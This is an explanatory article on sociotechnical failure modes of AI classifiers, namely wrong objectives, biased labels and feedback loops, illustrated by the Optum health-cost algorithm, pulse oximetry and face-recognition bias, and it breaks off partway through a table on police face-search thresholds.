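# Sociotechnical failure modes of AI: wrong objectives, biased data and feedback loops

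## How an algorithm and its setting can fail together

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use computer programs to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. These programs can work as designed and still cause harm, because the result also depends on the records they rely on and the people who act on their output. Researchers call these failures sociotechnical because the cause lies partly in the technology and partly in the social arrangements around it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists several public cases. In the Netherlands, a fraud-detection system for childcare benefits disproportionately flagged low-income families and minorities, and wrongful accusations followed, with devastating financial consequences. Austria's public employment service scored job seekers on their prospects and systematically gave lower scores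 to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes.

Both systems are classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, often by giving each case a score and applying a threshold. Most of the evidence on racial bias in algorithms concerns classifiers, so it helps to know how organisations build and use them.

### From a goal to a decision, and back to the data

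In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) describe machine learning as a loop of measurement, learning, action and feedback, and work through a hiring problem. An employer wants to hire good employees, but personnel files don't record who is a "good employee", so the employer picks a recorded outcome to predict, such as the average performance review after two years. This outcome is the model's label. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Barocas and colleagues consider the choice of label especially critical, because an error in defining it is certain to carry over into the predictions, while an error in another variable may not. A poor choice can cause objective misspecification, in which the system is optimized for a goal that differs from the one its users or the public care about. For example, a US health algorithm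 used past costs as a proxy for medical need.

The employer then collects records, with one row for each past employee. Each row holds the label and some features, which are facts available at the time of hiring (here a college grade average and an interview score). If managers rate one group lower for equal work, the label contains an error that differs between groups, which is called label bias. The records also have no reviews for rejected applicants, so nobody knows how they would have done. Outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision are called selective labels.

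Next, a learning algorithm searches for a function *f* whose predictions *ŷ* = *f*(*x*) from the features *x* are as close as possible, on average, to the labels *y* in the file. The algorithm has no general way to tell a useful pattern (smoking goes with cancer) from a stereotype. Leaving group membership out of the file does not solve this, because other features correlate with it, as the grade average does in the hiring example. Developers usually check the model on records they held back from the fitting, but those records come from the same file and have the same kind of label, so a model that accurately reproduces prejudiced reviews will pass.

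The firm hires an applicant if the score *ŷ* is above a threshold *τ* and rejects the rest. In this example, the number of vacancies determines *τ*. In other settings, a judge or doctor may treat the score only as advice, and can weigh it against other information or ignore it. If many employers buy the same model, an applicant it underrates will get the same low score from each of them.

Decisions based on a model's prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Barocas and colleagues cite evidence from US criminal courts that detention before trial raises a defendant's chance of conviction. Researchers can estimate this effect among otherwise similar people because defendants come before bail judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. If a court set bail by a risk score and then judged the score by how the cases ended, the score would look better than it was.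 Prediction that changes the outcomes or the population it predicts is called performative prediction.

A system's effects on people produce new records, and when its outputs change the data it later learns from, the result is a feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) identifies five places where a decision can feed back into the process, and all five can occur in lending. A refusal may discourage similar people from applying. A loan may change a borrower's real ability to repay, or only the credit score that lenders see. A high interest rate, charged because the model predicted default, makes default more likely. And the lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan.

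### Coal mines and the sociotechnical system

The idea that a machine and its users form one system predates machine learning and comes from British coal mining. In 1949, output in the newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation, and the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was looking for ways of working that might help. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that Ken Bamforth, an Institute fellow and former miner, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire. On a new seam he found men working in largely self-governing groups that swapped jobs and shifts, with high output and few accidents. The prevailing "longwall" method, which Trist and Bamforth (1951) studied in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors. Trist proposed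 treating a workplace as a socio-technical system of people and equipment, in which output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the two fit together.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, tested this by comparing two longwall faces at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the first, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay; cuttermen earned by the yard and fillers concentrated on tons. On the second, 41 men rotated through the tasks and shared one pay sheet equally. Cuttermen on the first face did not mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out, and fillers set roof supports with little thought for the men who had to move them. The men there spent a quarter of all working time on jobs that one group had made for another. After adjusting for differences in the seams and the haulage, the researchers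 estimated that the first face achieved 78 percent of its potential output and the second 95 percent. Men were absent for 20.0 percent of shifts on the first face and 8.2 percent on the second.

They cautioned that one pair of faces could show the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size. The faces also differed in both pay and task rotation, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Both faces used the same kind of cutting machinery, so the machinery is unlikely to explain the gap.

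In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf complain that policymakers and companies now use the word "sociotechnical" loosely, and insist that it is not a synonym for "messy" or "ethical". Their own usage is close to Trist's. They argue that a technology's performance comes from how its design interacts with the organisations, labour and conventions around it, and that studying this interaction complements technical testing. In AI, a sociotechnical system is an algorithm together with the people, organisations, rules and records it works among.

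### Failure modes and joint failure

The term "failure mode" comes from safety engineering. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, engineers list the functions of a component or the steps of a process, work out how each could go wrong, and identify the cause and the impact. A failure mode is a specific way a system comes to cause harm, not the harm itself. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, applied the term to programs that produce text, images, audio or video. For them, a failure mode can lie in the technical system, in its creators or users, or in the social structures that interact with it. They worked backwards from 499 publicly reported incidents, so their method is closer to accident investigation than to design.

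In some of those incidents, someone presented AI-generated false information in court. Li and colleagues recorded two failure modes for such cases and judged that the harm required both: the system stated falsehoods as fact, and the user did not check them.

By that reasoning, a harm is a joint failure if changing either the algorithm or the setting alone would prevent it. For example, the falsehoods would have stayed out of court if the system had been more accurate or if the user had looked them up.

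A model's error rate alone cannot show whether it will work well in its setting. Suppose a model predicts which of a city's 10,000 tenants will miss rent payments next year, and 1,000 actually will. The model flags 700 of them, along with 900 of the 9,000 who would have paid. Counting the 300 it missed, it is wrong about 1,200 people, or 12 percent.

The same model, with the same error rate, can harm different people in different settings. In one setting, a county office phones everyone on the list and offers help with the rent. (Baumann helped build a real outreach system for rental assistance with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania.) The 900 people flagged by mistake suffer little more harm than an unnecessary call, while the 300 the model missed lose out. In the other setting, landlords refuse to renew the lease of anyone on the list. Now 900 reliable tenants lose their homes, and the 300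 missed tenants benefit from the mistake.

The model and the landlords' policy together cause the harm to the 900 tenants flagged by mistake. Changing either one alone would spare them, whether the model stopped raising those false alarms or the landlords offered flagged tenants a payment plan. The 700 tenants whom the model flagged correctly also lose their homes, but only a change in policy would help them, because a perfectly accurate model would still flag them.

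The test is informative only if one first specifies which changes count, for example a different label or threshold for the algorithm, and a different use of the score or an added check for its setting. If switching the model off counted, every harm involving an algorithm would be a joint failure, because that would spare the 700 as well. The test also requires causal evidence, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that public incident reports often do not permit causal conclusions, so in real cases the answer will often be a judgement.

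Some harms have so many contributing causes that no single change removes them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares this problem to the recovery from Hurricane Katrina, which concentrated on the broken levee and led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay argues that AI safety work makes a similar mistake when each company reduces the hazards of its own component and nobody checks whether harm falls. On this view, if changing an algorithm doesn't remove a harm, the algorithm may still be one of the causes, and several parts may need to change at once.

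The two settings in the tenant example would also produce different records. If the county's help works, many flagged tenants pay their rent, and a model retrained on those payments may rate similar people as safe and stop flagging them. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, in which an early system associated asthma with a lower risk from pneumonia, probably because patients with asthma were more likely to receive hospital care. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

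### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

Losing a lease is a harm of allocation, in which a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job, from some group of people. A harm of representation occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 works on harms from algorithms and found these two categories well established, along with a third for systems that work less well for some groups. They grouped the remaining harms into harms between individuals and harms to society at large.

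A single system can both deny people opportunities and spread stereotypes about them. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe a search engine that showed advertisements for arrest records more often when people searched for names common among Black Americans. If a lender saw the advertisements and turned an applicant down, that would be a harm of allocation, but the advertisements would spread a stereotype even if no lender saw them. Barocas and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the system maximises clicks and users click more on advertisements that fit their stereotypes, in which case the prejudice came from the users.

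Harms of representation can occur even when the data are accurate. In 2018, women made up 5 percent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. Better measurement cannot settle whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same proportion, because that is a question about values. Mathematical definitions of fairness mostly concern decisions about individuals, so they address harms of allocation rather than harms of representation.

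### Three faults that need different repairs

Suresh and Guttag argue that "biased data", a common explanation for these failures, covers too many problems to guide a repair. In their hypothetical example, an engineer's smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces because it was trained on too few of them, and collecting more pictures of women improves it. Her colleague's model for predicting job candidates' suitability rates women lower, and collecting more records of women changes nothing. The model already had plenty of records, but they were labeled with people's opinions of the candidates rather than their actual qualifications, and the new records had the same flaw.

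A wrong objective can cause harm even with flawless data. A court can accurately record whether a defendant appeared for trial, but a model that predicts non-appearance groups people who could not get time off work with people who fled. The court may not want to treat them alike. Biased data can also undermine a sensible objective. Boston's Street Bump project used residents' smartphones to detect potholes, but its data covered wealthier districts better because more residents there owned smartphones.

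A feedback loop can skew data that started out balanced. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of which was less interested, on average, in a particular item. Users who were not recommended the item left, and new users joined in proportion to the groups' current sizes. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. Because this result follows from the simulation's assumptions, it shows that a loop can create a skew but not how often real loops do. Loops can also correct errors. In another run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, and new observations of that group's users gradually reduced the error.

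The three faults often occur together because each step in the process affects the next. Suppose the employer's performance reviews reward long hours more than good work, and managers also rate women lower for equal performance. The model recommends fewer women, the firm hires fewer, and next year's training data contain fewer reviews of women. Hiring some applicants at random would weaken the loop, but the same managers would underrate women in the new reviews. Fairer reviews would improve the label, but the firm would still not know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Even with both changes, the model would favor long hours over good work.

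## Objectives that stand in for the real goal: health costs and health needs

The health algorithm mentioned earlier, which used costs as a proxy for medical need, is an unusually well-documented case of a wrong objective. Hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so they use software to decide who should get it. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. Most are proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how they work. But for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to one widely used tool's scores, inputs and objective, and to the medical records of the patients it scored. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth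 algorithm* (2019) identified the tool as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

The study covered insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The tool calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

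### Equal costs, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

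Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. This score was nearly calibrated for cost but far from calibrated for illness. Because its label was total medical spending in the coming year, a developer who checked the score against that label would have found almost nothing wrong.

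Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A Black patient generated $1,801 less in costs per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than one with the same specific conditions. This gap does not show up in average spending, because Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540). The system also spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

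Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two explanations. Poorer patients can struggle to use care even when they have insurance, because they lack transport or can't leave work or children. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust. The researchers cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, in which those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Their own data do not show how much each factor contributes.

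### Why a perfect cost model would still be biased

A simple formula shows how the bias arises. Suppose a patient's yearly cost *C* equals their need *N* multiplied by an access factor *a*, which is the amount the health system spends per unit of need. The access factor differs between two groups, so for a patient in group *g*:

*C* = *a*<sub>*g*</sub> × *N*

A programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least *τ* will, if its predictions are perfect, accept a patient when

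*N* ≥ *τ* / *a*<sub>*g*</sub>

The lower the access factor, the sicker a patient must be to get in.

For example, suppose the health system spends $5,000 per unit of need on group 1 and $4,000 on group 2, and the threshold is $20,000. Patients in group 1 qualify with 4 units of need, while those in group 2 must have 5. Each group has 1,000 patients and the same pattern of illness: 60 patients have 4 units of need, 30 have 5, 10 have 6, and the rest have 3 or fewer. The programme accepts 100 patients from group 1 and only 40 from group 2. The 60 patients in group 2 with 4 units of need miss out because they cost only $16,000 each, while the 60 equally sick patients in group 1 are accepted. If the programme ranked patients by need and drew lots to break ties, the same 140 places would go to about 70 patients from each group.

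More data would not help, because the predictions in this example are already exact. Adding race to an imperfect cost model could make things worse, since the model could then predict lower costs for group 2 patients than for other patients with the same diagnoses.

In the hospital study, an access factor about 21 percent lower for Black patients would produce the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions. This estimate is only a rough guide, because real spending does not rise in exact proportion to the number of conditions and access varies widely within each group.

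The bias is a joint failure in the sense defined earlier. If equally sick patients received equal care, ranking them by cost would not put one group at a disadvantage. A better label could also reduce the bias, even while care remained unequal. The case shows how objective misspecification and label bias can overlap, since the insurance claims recorded spending accurately but spending understated Black patients' need.

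### What happened when the researchers changed the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

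| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The model became less accurate at finding expensive patients. The group's share of all costs fell by about a quarter, from 16.5 to 12.1 percent, which a hospital concerned with its total bill might notice. But its share of avoidable costs, which such programmes have the best chance of reducing, hardly changed, falling from 18.7 to 18.2 percent. The model trained on chronic conditions also found considerably more illness.

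A separate simulation in the same study raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, far more than any of the retrained models did. The researchers kept the original scores and trained no new model. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. One likely reason for the larger increase is that the swaps went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the threshold could never gain a place. The simulation also used patients' actual health, which a model can only predict.

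Doctors could in principle have corrected the scores, since they saw information from patients' health records and made many of the enrolment decisions, but the enrolment process as a whole corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking the same number of patients at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3 percent, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent. Enrolment also did not favour sicker patients overall. The people enrolled had 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent under random selection. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these comparisons do not isolate the doctors' judgement.

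### The case for predicting cost

Cost was a defensible label. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most from them. Insurers also already record costs in detail. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the accuracy of ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar models. The Star Tribune quoted UnitedHealth's response that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

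That response is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether hospitals should have used a cost prediction to find patients who needed care. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that care management mainly prevents medical crises and increases some other spending, such as on primary care. On that view, total cost was a questionable target even for a hospital that cared only about money. UnitedHealth also said that the score was "just one of many data elements", according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Judging by the enrolment figures, the other information made little difference to racial balance at this hospital.

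*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how developers arrive at such labels. It draws on interviews with 15 data scientists, seven in healthcare and eight in education, about how they turn vague concepts such as "healthcare need" into something a model can predict. The interviewees could rarely collect new data for the purpose, so they used what was available. They wanted an outcome that was valid, but also simple, predictable, cheap to obtain and usable elsewhere. If an outcome proved hard to predict, they might swap it for another. Healthcare cost does well on nearly all of these criteria, which makes it attractive even when its validity is doubtful.

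A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis in medical data. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have diabetes without any record of it. If Black patients in the hospital study had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in need was larger than the recorded difference of one condition, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still underestimate their need. The laboratory results are only a partial check, because they exist only for patients who had tests.

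The study has other limits. It covers patients at one academic hospital and excludes uninsured people, whose access to care is probably worse. Its comparison of Black and White patients does not show how race combines with factors such as ethnicity or income. Like the hospital, it also assumes that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, a causal claim that neither the tool nor the study tested.

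### The repair and the regulators

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients, so the bias was not peculiar to one hospital, although nobody repeated the enrolment comparison nationally. The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same kind of data and training process. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. That is a strong result for a small technical change, but the editors of *Science* overstated it when they wrote in their summary that dropping cost as a proxy eliminates the bias.

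In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to stop using the tool unless it could show that the tool did not discriminate, Star Tribune reported. In May 2024, the US government published a regulation on discrimination in health programmes (Federal Register, 2024), with a section on tools that support decisions about patient care. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* that this section covers software and even paper flowcharts, including tools that assess patients' health or their eligibility for care.

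The regulation, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bars healthcare organisations from using these tools to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure race" or another protected characteristic, and reduce the risk from those tools. The Optum tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a hospital that checked only for such inputs would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to the tool.

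These duties took effect in May 2025. At the time, the health department's enforcement plans were unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. In June 2026, the department announced that a court had struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity but that its core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026).

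### Goodhart's law and omitted objectives

The health algorithm is one example of how hard it is to state objectives correctly. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) think policymakers should worry most about misspecified objectives whose faults, like this algorithm's, do not show up in tests and become apparent only over time or at scale.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Marilyn Strathern later generalised this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to say that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The health case fits the law only loosely, because the bias could appear without anyone manipulating costs. The gap between cost and need already existed, and the tool built it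 into the allocation of care by ranking patients by cost.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a proxy and a goal are positively correlated, the choice that maximises one need not maximise the other. It also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful under stronger optimisation. The size of the problem depends partly on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for a proxy that differs from the true goal by some error. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, picking the highest scores remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and picking still higher ones can become useless or even harmful. For instance, if a few patients had very large bills after accidents, they could fill the top of a cost ranking even if cost tracked chronic illness well among everyone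 else.

An objective can also leave out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a mathematical model in which people care about *L* attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the system could improve its score by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

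This need not be a disaster, because the missing attributes might matter little or have a tolerable minimum. The second theorem gives two conditions under which continued optimization eventually pushes overall value below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included. The first is that the possible states that reach any given level of overall value lie within a bounded region, so that pushing any attribute far enough eventually makes things worse or becomes impossible. Diminishing returns can produce this. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough to allow such a loss.

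Their example is a recommendation system with four equally valuable attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. The squares of the attributes' values can add up to at most 100. The best outcome gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only two of them raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero, whereas the unlimited losses in the theorem require attributes that can keep falling.

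The theorem does not explain the hospital's results, because the programme had a fixed capacity and the tool only ranked patients. The access factor explains them with far weaker assumptions. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, also records a concern about how far the paper's results apply to current real-world settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use their model to study two repairs. The first is to have the system leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, so that improving the proxy produces real gains, though this is hard to guarantee when nobody has a full list of attributes. The second is to keep revising the objective as conditions change, which works in the model if the system wastes no resources and does not move too fast for the people revising it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell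 and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI objectives to business contracts, whose drafters also cannot put everything they intend into enforceable terms. A hospital could revise its objective by checking each year how sick the enrolled patients are and changing the label if one group has to be sicker to get in.

### Finding a bad label before using it

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias after the tool was in wide use, and only because they could link its scores to health records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called AEquity that could reveal a bad label earlier. It trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimates how many records the network needs to learn each group's patterns. If this number differs greatly between the Black and White patients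 whom a label marks as high-risk, the label may be selecting different kinds of patients from each group.

The researchers tested the method on the health-cost data with a sample of 1,024 patients. For total costs, the difference between the high-risk groups was 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. For chronic conditions, they could not distinguish the difference from zero. Models for all three labels had similar predictive power, so comparing accuracy between races would not have revealed the problem. This is encouraging for such a small sample, but the researchers already knew which label was biased. The method also requires that the candidates include a better label, and it cannot establish why groups differ. Two groups could look equally learnable under a label that measures need badly for both.

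In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) tests whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than an unintended one that it should not be predicting. The test first rescales the model's scores separately for each outcome to make the errors comparable, then checks whether the error is reliably larger for the unintended outcome. If it is, this is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the unintended outcome. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

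Coston tried the test on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its predictions correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with first-year grades (0.22). A second model, trained to make race harder to infer, also did not pass, even though its correlation with race was 0.10, lower than its correlation with any of the intended outcomes. About 93 percent of the people in the data were White, which limits what the test could detect.

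The test depends on someone naming the right forbidden quantity. The Optum tool would probably have passed a test that compared cost with race, because its scores carried little information about race. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th. To find the fault, a tester would have had to check whether the tool predicted cost better than illness, and a company that considers cost a legitimate target has little reason to make that comparison.

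*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that ethics committees, funders and journals should make developers justify their target before anyone calculates a fairness measure. It lists the use of cost as a stand-in for need as a standard example of a wrong target, and offers ten questions for reviewers. How well these work will depend on whether the reviewers know enough about the setting to doubt a plausible target. In the hospital's case, they would have needed to know that equally sick patients do not receive equal care.

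## How unequal treatment enters training data

The health algorithm went wrong even though its cost data were accurate. Data can also mislead when they omit some people, when an instrument or official records one group less accurately than others, or when nobody observed what happened to the people a bank or court turned away.

| Route | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing groups | The sample holds too few people from a group for a model to learn its patterns | Face recognition |
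| Unequal measurement | Records of a feature or an outcome contain more error for one group | Police records, pulse oximeters |
| Selective labels | Outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision | Loans, bail |
| Accurate records of an unequal world | The data correctly describe a society that treats groups differently | Hiring, text from the web |

Names for some of these problems vary. In *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026) call missing groups "representation bias" and treat label bias as the kind of measurement bias that affects outcomes. They also warn that the problems interact, so fixing one alone may not be enough.

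### How recording rates create a false difference

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 20 percent of each group commit an offence in a given year. Police record 60 percent of the offences in group A but only 30 percent of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol A's neighbourhoods more heavily. If *p* is the true rate of offending, *r* is the share of offences that police record, and police never record an innocent person, the rate in the labels for group *g* is

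*ℓ*<sub>*g*</sub> = *r*<sub>*g*</sub> × *p*<sub>*g*</sub>

Suppose 20 percent of people in both group A and group B offend, but 60 percent of offenders in A are recorded and only 30 percent in B. The labels then mark 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percent of group A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent of group B as offenders. A model trained on these labels would predict that people in A are twice as likely to offend, although the two groups offend at the same rate. If the model had little information except neighbourhood, and an agency flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10 percent, it would flag all of group A and nobody in group B.

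More data of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimated gap of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With a million in each, the margin shrinks to less than a tenth of a point, but the estimate is still 6 points when the true gap is zero. Testing on held-back records would not expose the error, because they would contain it too.

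The labels cannot even show that something is wrong. Police who recorded 60 percent of offences in both groups would produce the same 12 and 6 percent if the true rates were 20 and 10 percent. To tell the two situations apart, someone needs evidence from outside the police files, such as a survey. In Oakland, California, Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, notes, survey data suggest that drug use is spread fairly evenly across the city, while police reports of it are concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods. (Sending more patrols to those neighbourhoods can then produce still more reports.)

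An analyst who knew the recording rates could divide by them and recover 20 percent for both groups. That would correct the averages, but the file would still list 80 offenders in group A and 140 in group B as having done nothing, and the analyst could not identify them. Surveys also have errors, since some people hide their drug use.

### Pulse oximeters

Instruments can also be less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, which can make the reading too high. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood. When the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring reading of 92 to 96 percent, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, under 88 percent, in 11.7 percent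 of measurements for Black patients and 3.6 percent for White patients.

Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, point out that this threefold difference matters for every AI model that takes oxygen readings as an input. How much it matters depends on the label. If a model predicts deaths, and its data include enough Black patients and some indication of skin tone, it could learn that a reading of 94 carries more risk for darker-skinned patients. If it predicts whether the oximeter reading will fall below 90, the same error is in both the input and the label, so the model can't learn from the data to correct it. Many hospital labels fall between these two cases. Admission to intensive care, for example, depends partly on the decisions of doctors who have seen the oximeter reading.

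### Face recognition and missing groups

Developers train a face recognition program on pairs of photographs, adjusting it to give a high similarity score to two photos of the same person and a low score to photos of different people. In use, the program reports a match when the score is above a threshold. A program trained on few Black faces has had little training in telling Black people apart, so it may produce a false positive by scoring photos of two different Black people above the threshold.

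Early evidence came from the simpler task of guessing gender from a photo. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of the faces in one standard test set and 86.2 percent in another, so a product could do well on these tests while failing many darker-skinned people. They then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on a more balanced set. The products misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time. According to Gebru, Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months.

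In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of face-matching programs and found that most had different error rates for different demographic groups. The trade publication ID Tech reports that NIST tested 189 algorithms, and that African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false positive in database searches.

Accuracy has improved greatly since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, as of March 2026, the best program at comparing two mugshots missed one true match in 500 when set to make one false match in a million comparisons. Harder photos raise the error rate considerably. The same program missed about one match in 30 when one photo came from a kiosk. Surveillance footage is usually worse still, and nobody has a large collection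 of it with known identities on which to measure the errors.

Large relative differences between groups remain. In NIST's results from March 2025, the ten most accurate programs produced on average about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The most accurate program wrongly matched West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, compared with one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. These ratios are uncertain because the narrowest groups have the least data, and because cameras and labelling errors differ between countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the company sees a racial gap of about 1.5 times in practice.

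Missing training data probably explain part of the gap. Programs developed in East Asia have done better on East Asian faces, while Western programs have done better on White ones. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation as only one possible cause of false positives, and attributes most of them to anatomical similarity between faces. Photos can also differ between groups even when each group has the same number. One dataset with equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian faces showed the Asian and Indian faces at a larger size.

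### Choosing a threshold for police searches

The threshold also affects who bears the errors. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photos, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the program they used. The test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database, and the share that returned a wrong person when the right one was not.

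| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
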